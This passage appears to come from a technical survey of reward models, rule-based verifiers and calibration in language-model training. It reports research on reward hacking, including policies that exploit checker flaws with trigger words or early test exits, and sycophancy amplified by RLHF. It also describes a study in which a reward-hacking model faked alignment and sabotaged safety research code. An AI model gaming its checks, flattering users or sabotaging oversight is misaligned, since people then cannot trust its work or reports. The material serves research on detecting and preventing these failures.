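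Random disagreement among raters narrows the gaps between scores, but with enough comparisons, the response that raters usually prefer still scores higher. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the effect of a taste that most raters share. Replacing people with language models doesn't necessarily help. The models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but judges that agree can still share a bias.

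*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured such biases by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four open reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. A majority of three is noisy, so some of this disagreement is human error. But the features had a slight negative correlation with the human choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

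The training data partly explains this. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. These features predict choices a little better than chance and are much easier to detect than a sound argument.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how reward models come to rely on such shortcuts. They trained the same small model on 25 subsets of each of two preference datasets, then compared its predictions for a pair with and without that pair in the training data. On unseen pairs, the reward models favoured longer responses and ones that complied with the request. They predicted a rater's preference for a brief answer or a refusal much better when that pair had been in the training data. In one dataset, with responses from 21 language models, the strongest influence on the predictions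 was which model had written the response. These correlations don't establish what the reward models compute internally.

Disagreement among raters may contribute to this reliance on shortcuts. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

Agreement with the user is a more serious case because it can conflict with the truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

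They also proved that when training optimizes the reward only weakly, a behaviour becomes more common if responses that show it score higher, on average, than those that don't. Suppose the reference model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and endorsement scores 0.5 higher than correction, which corresponds to 62% of raters preferring it. With β = 0.2, the odds of endorsement grow by a factor of 12, and the optimal policy endorses the mistake 75% of the time. If the reference model endorsed it only 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy would do so about 1.2% of the time.

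Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Sampling more responses made sycophancy more common on prompts where endorsement scored higher, and rarer on the others. They suggest, but did not test, that raters may be most biased when judging answers to their own questions, since they may share the misconception in the prompt.

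### Over-optimisation

As a policy moves away from the reference model, it produces responses unlike those that raters compared, and the reward model's errors matter more. The predicted score can keep rising while quality, as raters would judge it, stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

Measuring it with people would take a vast number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Besides RL, they tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d standing for the square root of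 KL(π ‖ π₀), two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b·d)

RL: gold gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For RL, the gain would fall to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, if the formula held that far.

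The square root follows from a short calculation if scores under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Weighting each response by exp(r/β) raises the average score by s²/β and produces a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2·KL). Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any distribution of scores, the largest gain in the reward being optimised is exactly β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL between the policy and the reference model.

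An error in the reward multiplies a response's odds just as a real difference in quality does, so its effect also grows exponentially as β falls.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' RL formula to DPO-type methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rate.

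### How much comparison data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but found no clean rule for how much. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from the reference model.

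The K part is the square root derived above. The log M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in their theoretical model the policy learns nothing about any others. The best of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s lies about s√(2 log n) above the average, so even a perfect ranking of every compared response can yield a gain of only about s√(2 log 2M).

To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variance in that score. A curve in √M explained 80.3%, and a straight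 line in M explained 57.1%.

√(log M) and plain log M fit the data almost equally well, with plain log M explaining 99.0% for that proxy. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, the fit fell to around 95–96%. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses the reference model had already written, and did not train a policy with RL or use human judgements.

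When data is the limit, the law says the gain grows in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain therefore requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to M⁴. Starting from 600 comparisons, that is about 130 billion. Going from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. These figures ignore the intercept in the fitted curves, which could change them considerably at small M. The same 500-fold increase in data roughly doubles log M, so it justifies only about twice the KL budget. Optimising further would risk the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

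### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. On Sunday it changed the system prompt in response to the model's behaviour, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

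The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users who press the buttons are judging answers to their own questions, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the new reward's effect.

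OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results on its standard tests looked good, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users.

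In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. The company later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look positive.

### Remedies and their limits

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked much like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

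Developers can average the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of models grows, training on the average approaches the result of training on the true reward, provided that the models' errors are unbiased. Reward hacking persists when the models share errors, and models trained on the same raters' choices are likely to share a bias toward long answers or answers that agree with the user.

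Correcting the training data targets the shared bias itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the exaggerated response was the rejected one. The reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall score on a standard benchmark stayed about the same. The improvement is modest, and developers must know about a bias before they can write examples against it.

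A simpler correction is to subtract a penalty for the unwanted feature from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues did this for length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, neither of which happened without the penalty. Length and confidence both raised the reward, so once length was penalized, training increased confidence instead.

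They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend testing responses from the newly trained policy and tracking several features at once.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, the penalty would subtract 0.5 from the score of any response that endorses the mistake, returning the rate to 20%. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, which the policy might learn to evade. They have not yet tested the method in a full training run.

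In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged but penalise large gradients when training the policy. This steers training away from narrow peaks where a small change in the policy would sharply lower the reward. In comparisons judged by GPT, their policies won more often than policies trained with a KL penalty. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and it does not rule out broad regions where the reward is wrong, which could arise from a general preference for long answers.

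*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response from above average to below average, or the reverse. Training gives less weight to responses that a small change would move. This method had the highest win rate in most of the paper's summarisation and instruction-following tests, but another reward model judged the responses.

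Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model during RL. This supplies human judgements where the old reward model is least reliable, but Ackermann and colleagues note that it can be costly.

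## What does a rule-based verifier measure, and where does it fail?

Replacing the reward model with a program removes the raters' preferences from the reward. But the program checks only one property of a response, such as its last number. RL reinforces every response that has this property, including bad ones, and the program can reject good responses that lack it.

### What a pass certifies

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a stored reference. The comparison may use text rules, a numerical tolerance or algebra software. A pass means that the final answers matched, but the reasoning may still be wrong. In *Cliff* (2026), a second model that also judged the reasoning agreed with the answer checker on 85–90% of responses, and some of the disagreements were right answers with flawed reasoning.

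Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so a pass shows only how the program behaves on those inputs. Each problem in MBPP, a standard collection of short Python exercises, comes with three tests. A function meant to sort any list could pass three tests by returning three stored lists.

Formal proof checkers are the strictest rule-based verifiers. In a language such as Lean, software verifies every step of a proof, and a pass certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and others that were impossible to prove.

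When rules are too rigid, developers often use a language model to compare the response with the reference answer. This verifier can recognise correct answers that are phrased unusually, but it is a learned model, so its errors resemble those of a reward model.

### How GRPO turns passes into updates

GRPO, the usual RL algorithm for verifier rewards, computes each response's advantage from the rewards of its group, the responses sampled for the same prompt:

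advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight responses, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update multiplies each response's advantage by ∇log π(y) and averages over the group, so it raises the probability of the two correct responses and lowers that of the other six.

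| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large push, and so does a rare failure. If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

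A single wrong verdict changes the advantages of the whole group. If the checker rejects one of the two correct responses, that response's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and training discourages it. If the checker instead accepts one of the six incorrect responses, three responses pass, and the incorrect one gets an advantage of +1.29. If it rejects both correct responses, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

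Rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers to hard problems. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on 5,000 difficult mathematics questions and had two language models recheck the verifier's verdicts. Early in training, the verifier found no correct response for about 50% of the prompts, while the recheck found none for 35%. For about 15% of the prompts, then, the model had solved the problem at least once but received no credit.

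### Random errors shrink the learning signal

A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Let ρ⁺ be the share of incorrect responses that it accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct responses that it rejects. Suppose for now that a response's chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct.

Let r be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, 1 or 0. A correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, and an incorrect one earns ρ⁺. One formula covers both:

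average reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r

If a share c of the model's responses is correct, the average over all of them is ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · c. Subtracting this baseline removes the stray ρ⁺ and leaves

(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · (r − c) = J · (r − c)

A perfect verifier would give a signal of r − c. Random errors multiply that signal by Youden's index, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the verifier's two error rates. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has J = 0.7. When J is 0, correct and incorrect responses pass equally often, and when J is negative, incorrect responses pass more often.

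GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, which changes the size of the signal but not its sign. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case in an idealised model with very small training steps. If J is positive, the probability of a wrong answer falls toward zero, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is negative, this probability rises toward one.

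They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with no KL penalty, flipping the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. The scores are averages of five runs on 594 other problems:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
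| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The untrained model scored about 12.8%, so learning changed direction where the theory predicted. Every noisy run finished below the clean one after 1,410 steps, but the experiment is less informative about where longer training would have ended, and Rad and colleagues do not claim to know.

False positives harm training more than false negatives at the same J, possibly because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When the model is right 12.8% of the time, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong programs passes about 74% of all programs, while one that rejects 70% of correct programs passes about 4%. The second verifier's rewards have a smaller standard deviation because so few programs pass. In a large group, the average advantage of correct programs therefore exceeds that of wrong programs by 1.56 under the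 second verifier, compared with 0.68 under the first.

With a KL penalty, longer training can't fully compensate for noise. The average reward gap between correct and incorrect responses is now J, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). In the earlier three-solution example, with β = 0.2, training with a perfect verifier raised accuracy from 80% to 99.8%. With J = 0.4, the odds grow by a factor of 7.4 instead of 148, and the optimal policy reaches only 96.7%.

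### How often verifiers err

Answer checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three popular checkers on responses to problems from four training sets, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They typically rejected a correct answer because it was written in an equivalent form, such as "3 hours" for "180 minutes". They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems with more complicated answers.

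Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 responses that a common checker had marked wrong. Two language models, which had to agree on each response, judged 38.5% of them correct. A manual check of 200 of the responses judged correct supported the models' verdict in 199 cases. The most frequent cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

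A rule-based verifier's results depend heavily on how developers configure it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a rule that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

Tests for code mostly err in the other direction, by accepting wrong code. The survey reports that an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Writing more tests automatically does not easily fix this, because 61.9% of the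 repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference patch.

Language models used as verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong responses. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, the survey reports a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% for one such verifier, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based checker. J is therefore about 0.50 for the model and 0.90 for the rules. Model verifiers can also accept responses with no content, such as single symbols or stock openings like "Thought Process:". The average false positive rate on these was 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 14.6% with GPT-4o. One reward model for mathematics erred the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

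Researchers measured nearly all of these rates on fixed sets of responses. During RL the policy changes, and it can shift toward responses that the verifier grades incorrectly.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The formula for J assumes that a response can't influence its chance of a wrong verdict. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared such random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the response. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where exact checking is easy, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. The table gives the results of separate runs of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which scored 20.6% before training:

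| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

The model's score fell by 3.4 points when the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but the model lost the ability to do the task when the only wrong answers the verifier accepted were those containing a particular word.

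The two trigger words led to different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned as before. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every response passed, so the advantages in most groups were zero and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the model wrote what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. This routine always earned a reward of 1, while a model that adds correctly a fifth of the time earns only 0.2 on average by doing the arithmetic, so training replaced the arithmetic with the routine.

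Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage, under the exact checker, of responses that contain the trigger. They trained one model for each of 51 three-word triggers and found that it mattered how often the trigger appeared before training and whether its conditional advantage was positive.

The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and usually accompanied failures. When the checker rewarded it, the model kept repeating its instructions, and its reward under the exact checker fell to 0.02. "To the result" was about as common but accompanied correct working, and the reward under the exact checker levelled off at 0.68. "Let me verify" also accompanied failures but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The model learned to answer correctly without the phrase, and its reward under the exact checker reached 0.89.

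These results show that the damage from a verifier's errors is hard to predict. The checker that accepted near misses did more damage when it accepted only those on one side of the true value, even though this halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. The worst trigger in the table, "python", had almost no effect on an instruction-tuned model because the model never wrote it during training.

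Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. They withhold reward from one form of a correct answer, and the model can usually find another. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B, the other model in the study, added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic after a delay.

Real verifiers can produce the same collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the judge, a language model, wrongly accepted stock openings, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty responses.

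A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed test set can still be exploited by the policy it trains. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker and added a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers the rules rejected. This raised the policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks to 57.3, from 55.0 with the rules alone. When they fine-tuned the small model to check more accurately, the policy learned to produce outputs that it wrongly accepted, and scored at most 55.6.

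A gap in a verifier does not always lead to hacking. The survey describes a run in which weak MBPP tests let wrong programs pass, inflating the training reward by 8.37 points. Held-out accuracy barely changed, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy had apparently not found a general way to produce wrong programs that pass.

### When random noise does harm

The best-known evidence that RL tolerates noise is an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Flipping 40% of verdicts gives J = 0.2, so the theory predicts slow learning in the right direction.

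Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question together, which may help explain the result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that flipping a whole group of rewards reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to a share p of groups, the expected advantages are 1 − 2p times the correct ones. The ranking within each group either stays intact or reverses completely, and most groups keep the correct ranking as long as p is below one half.

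Scattered errors also distort the comparison within a group. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. With correct rewards, the best score was 0.900. Flipping the rewards for 10% of whole groups gave 0.891, flipping them for 10% of individual responses gave 0.864, and flipping 10% of individual test results gave 0.854. The last two figures come from only two runs each. Flipping whole groups lowered the score by about 2 points at 30% and substantially at 40%, with confidence intervals wide enough to allow larger losses.

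Tolerance also varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, which still leaves J at 0.4. In the arithmetic experiments, randomly rejecting half of the correct answers lowered OLMo3-7B's score by 13.5 points and Qwen's by 1.5. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well a model suits the task before RL begins.

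Some models improve even when the rewards are uninformative. The survey reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Memorisation of the benchmark is one of several competing explanations. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Improvement on MATH-500 despite noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence about learning from such rewards. The arithmetic results don't have this problem, because a program generated new sums.

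Wrong reference answers do more lasting damage than random flips when they match the model's own mistakes, because each one rewards an answer the model was already inclined to give. In work by Zhu and Kang that the survey covers, using the model's own errors as reference answers lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

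Weak judges cause a similar problem. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy scored 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each score comes from a single run, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates.

### Why the training record cannot reveal hacking

The reward shows a developer how many responses pass the verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how this number can rise while the model gets worse. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. If p is the share of responses that pass and q is the share of passing responses that are hacks, then the share of all responses that are correct is p(1 − q).

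Suppose training raises p from 60% to 70% while q rises from 30% to 45%. The reward has improved by 10 points, but the share of correct responses has fallen from 42% to 38.5%. In general, correctness falls while reward rises when

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because hacks make up a larger share of passing responses, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses pass.

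Whether q grows depends on how the network's weights link the different kinds of response. Let s_G be the average gradient for correct responses, the change in the weights that most quickly raises their combined log-probability. Let s_H and s_N be the same for hacks and rejected responses. In the idealised case of exact, continuous training, the hacked share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

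The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. Learning to produce the expected format could have this effect if hacks depend on the format even more than real solutions do. When leakage is negative, it restrains hacking. The second term is never negative. It grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common.

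Training logs alone, however detailed, aren't enough to tell whether the verifier is accepting hacks. Two versions of a task could have the same prompts, model and verifier, but every accepted response is correct in one, while some are hacks in the other. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so training leaves the same record of responses, probabilities and gradients. An alarm that relies only on this record would go off equally often in both versions, so it would detect hacking no more often than it raises a false alarm.

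Even if we know that some responses are hacks, we can't tell from the record which ones they are, because two assignments of correctness can disagree about any given response and still produce the same record. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. If the hacks and the correct responses were swapped, the same adjustment would suppress the correct ones. So the KL penalty can't guarantee this in general either.

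The proofs cover methods whose only information about correctness is the verifier's rewards. A person who reads the code, a second set of tests or a model with relevant domain knowledge can provide more information. Moya and colleagues call such checks audits and use them to correct the training update. Their correction lowers the probability of audited hacks, but they first remove the part of it that would change how fast the pass rate grows. Under their assumptions, any probability removed from hacks then goes to correct responses.

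An experiment tested this on a task in which a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a sequence of digits while the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and fine-tuning had already taught the model to produce some hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of responses passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them. The audits were always right, which may be hard to achieve for long programs or proofs.

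Checking that is less targeted also helps, but less reliably. In the arithmetic experiments, using the exact checker on one training step in ten was enough for learning to be delayed rather than plateau. To prevent the "python" collapse, Egashira and colleagues had to use the checker on every second step, and in most cases the model still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

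In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that the effects of hacking can spread well beyond the task. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, using either synthetic documents or instructions in the prompt, then trained it with RL on real Anthropic coding environments that were vulnerable to those tricks. One trick ended the program early with an exit code that signalled success, so the tests never ran.

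The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to be aligned while reasoning about harmful goals, and it cooperated with malicious users. As a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect.

After ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

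Three remedies were effective. The most direct was to stop the model from hacking during training. Another was to use more varied situations in the safety training. The third was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during RL that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The tests remained exploitable and the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. According to the researchers, the model otherwise associates cheating with being a bad actor in general, and the instruction breaks that association.

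The study doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks and chose environments where the tricks worked. It does show that a faulty verifier can change behaviour no one was scoring.

### Preference and verifier rewards compared

A policy can exploit either a reward model or a rule-based verifier. A reward model scores almost any text, so it is prone to gradual over-optimisation. A rule usually has fewer exploitable flaws, but exploiting any one of them may give the policy full reward.

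| | Preference reward | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is scored | How likely raters are to choose the response | Whether the final answer, program or formal proof passes a check |
| Coverage | Any prompt for which people can compare responses | Tasks with a reference answer, tests or a formal statement |
| Cost | Thousands of human comparisons, with new ones as the policy changes | Usually little per response, but someone must write and audit the references and tests |
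| Typical error | Favours features that raters share a taste for, such as length or agreement | Answer checkers reject unusual forms of correct answers, and tests accept wrong programs |
| How a policy exploits it | Exaggerates the favoured features until quality stalls or falls | Produces whatever passes without solving the task, such as a trigger phrase or an early exit from the tests |

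## What does each objective do to the variety and confidence of a model's answers?

Preference and verifier rewards score one response at a time, so they don't measure how a model divides its probability among possible answers. That division determines how far a user can trust the model's confidence and how much further attempts help.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. In the same way, a language model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

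Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, A and B. A is right 70% of the time, and the wording doesn't indicate when B is right. If the model answers A with probability q, its average SFT loss on the correct answers is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). Its expected reward from an exact verifier is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q).

| Probability of answering A | SFT loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
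| 70% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.70 |

As in the three-solution example, the loss is lowest when the model matches the true frequencies, while the reward keeps rising until the model always answers A. A KL penalty only partly counters this. With β = 0.2 and a reference model that matches the frequencies, the optimal policy still answers A about 95% of the time.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why cross-entropy tends to produce calibrated models. If a model gave its more likely statements too much probability overall, lowering those probabilities slightly would reduce the loss, so training should make that change. Their argument covers a single probability threshold, which is weaker than calibration at every level. Calibration doesn't prevent false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear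 only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the pretrained model's probabilities for options A to D on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often each option was right. After RL, they matched less well.

### Why pass/fail scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

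Pass/fail scoring encourages guessing. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones they reviewed give no credit for admitting uncertainty. A verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else creates the same incentive during training.

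"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, giving 1 point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p exceeds t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

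### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also have the model state its confidence as a probability, then use a scoring rule to grade that probability against the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Cross-entropy loss and the Brier score are both proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

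Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the verifier reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is now the stated confidence. An answer given with 70% confidence earns a reward of 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is 70%, its average reward is 0.49. Stating 100% confidence in the same answer would lower the average to 0.40.

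If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right receives an average reward of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence. Training on the Brier score alone would remove the incentive to choose the likeliest answer, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score.

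The logarithmic score behind cross-entropy fails for a related reason. If it were added to the verifier reward, a model could earn more by answering wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

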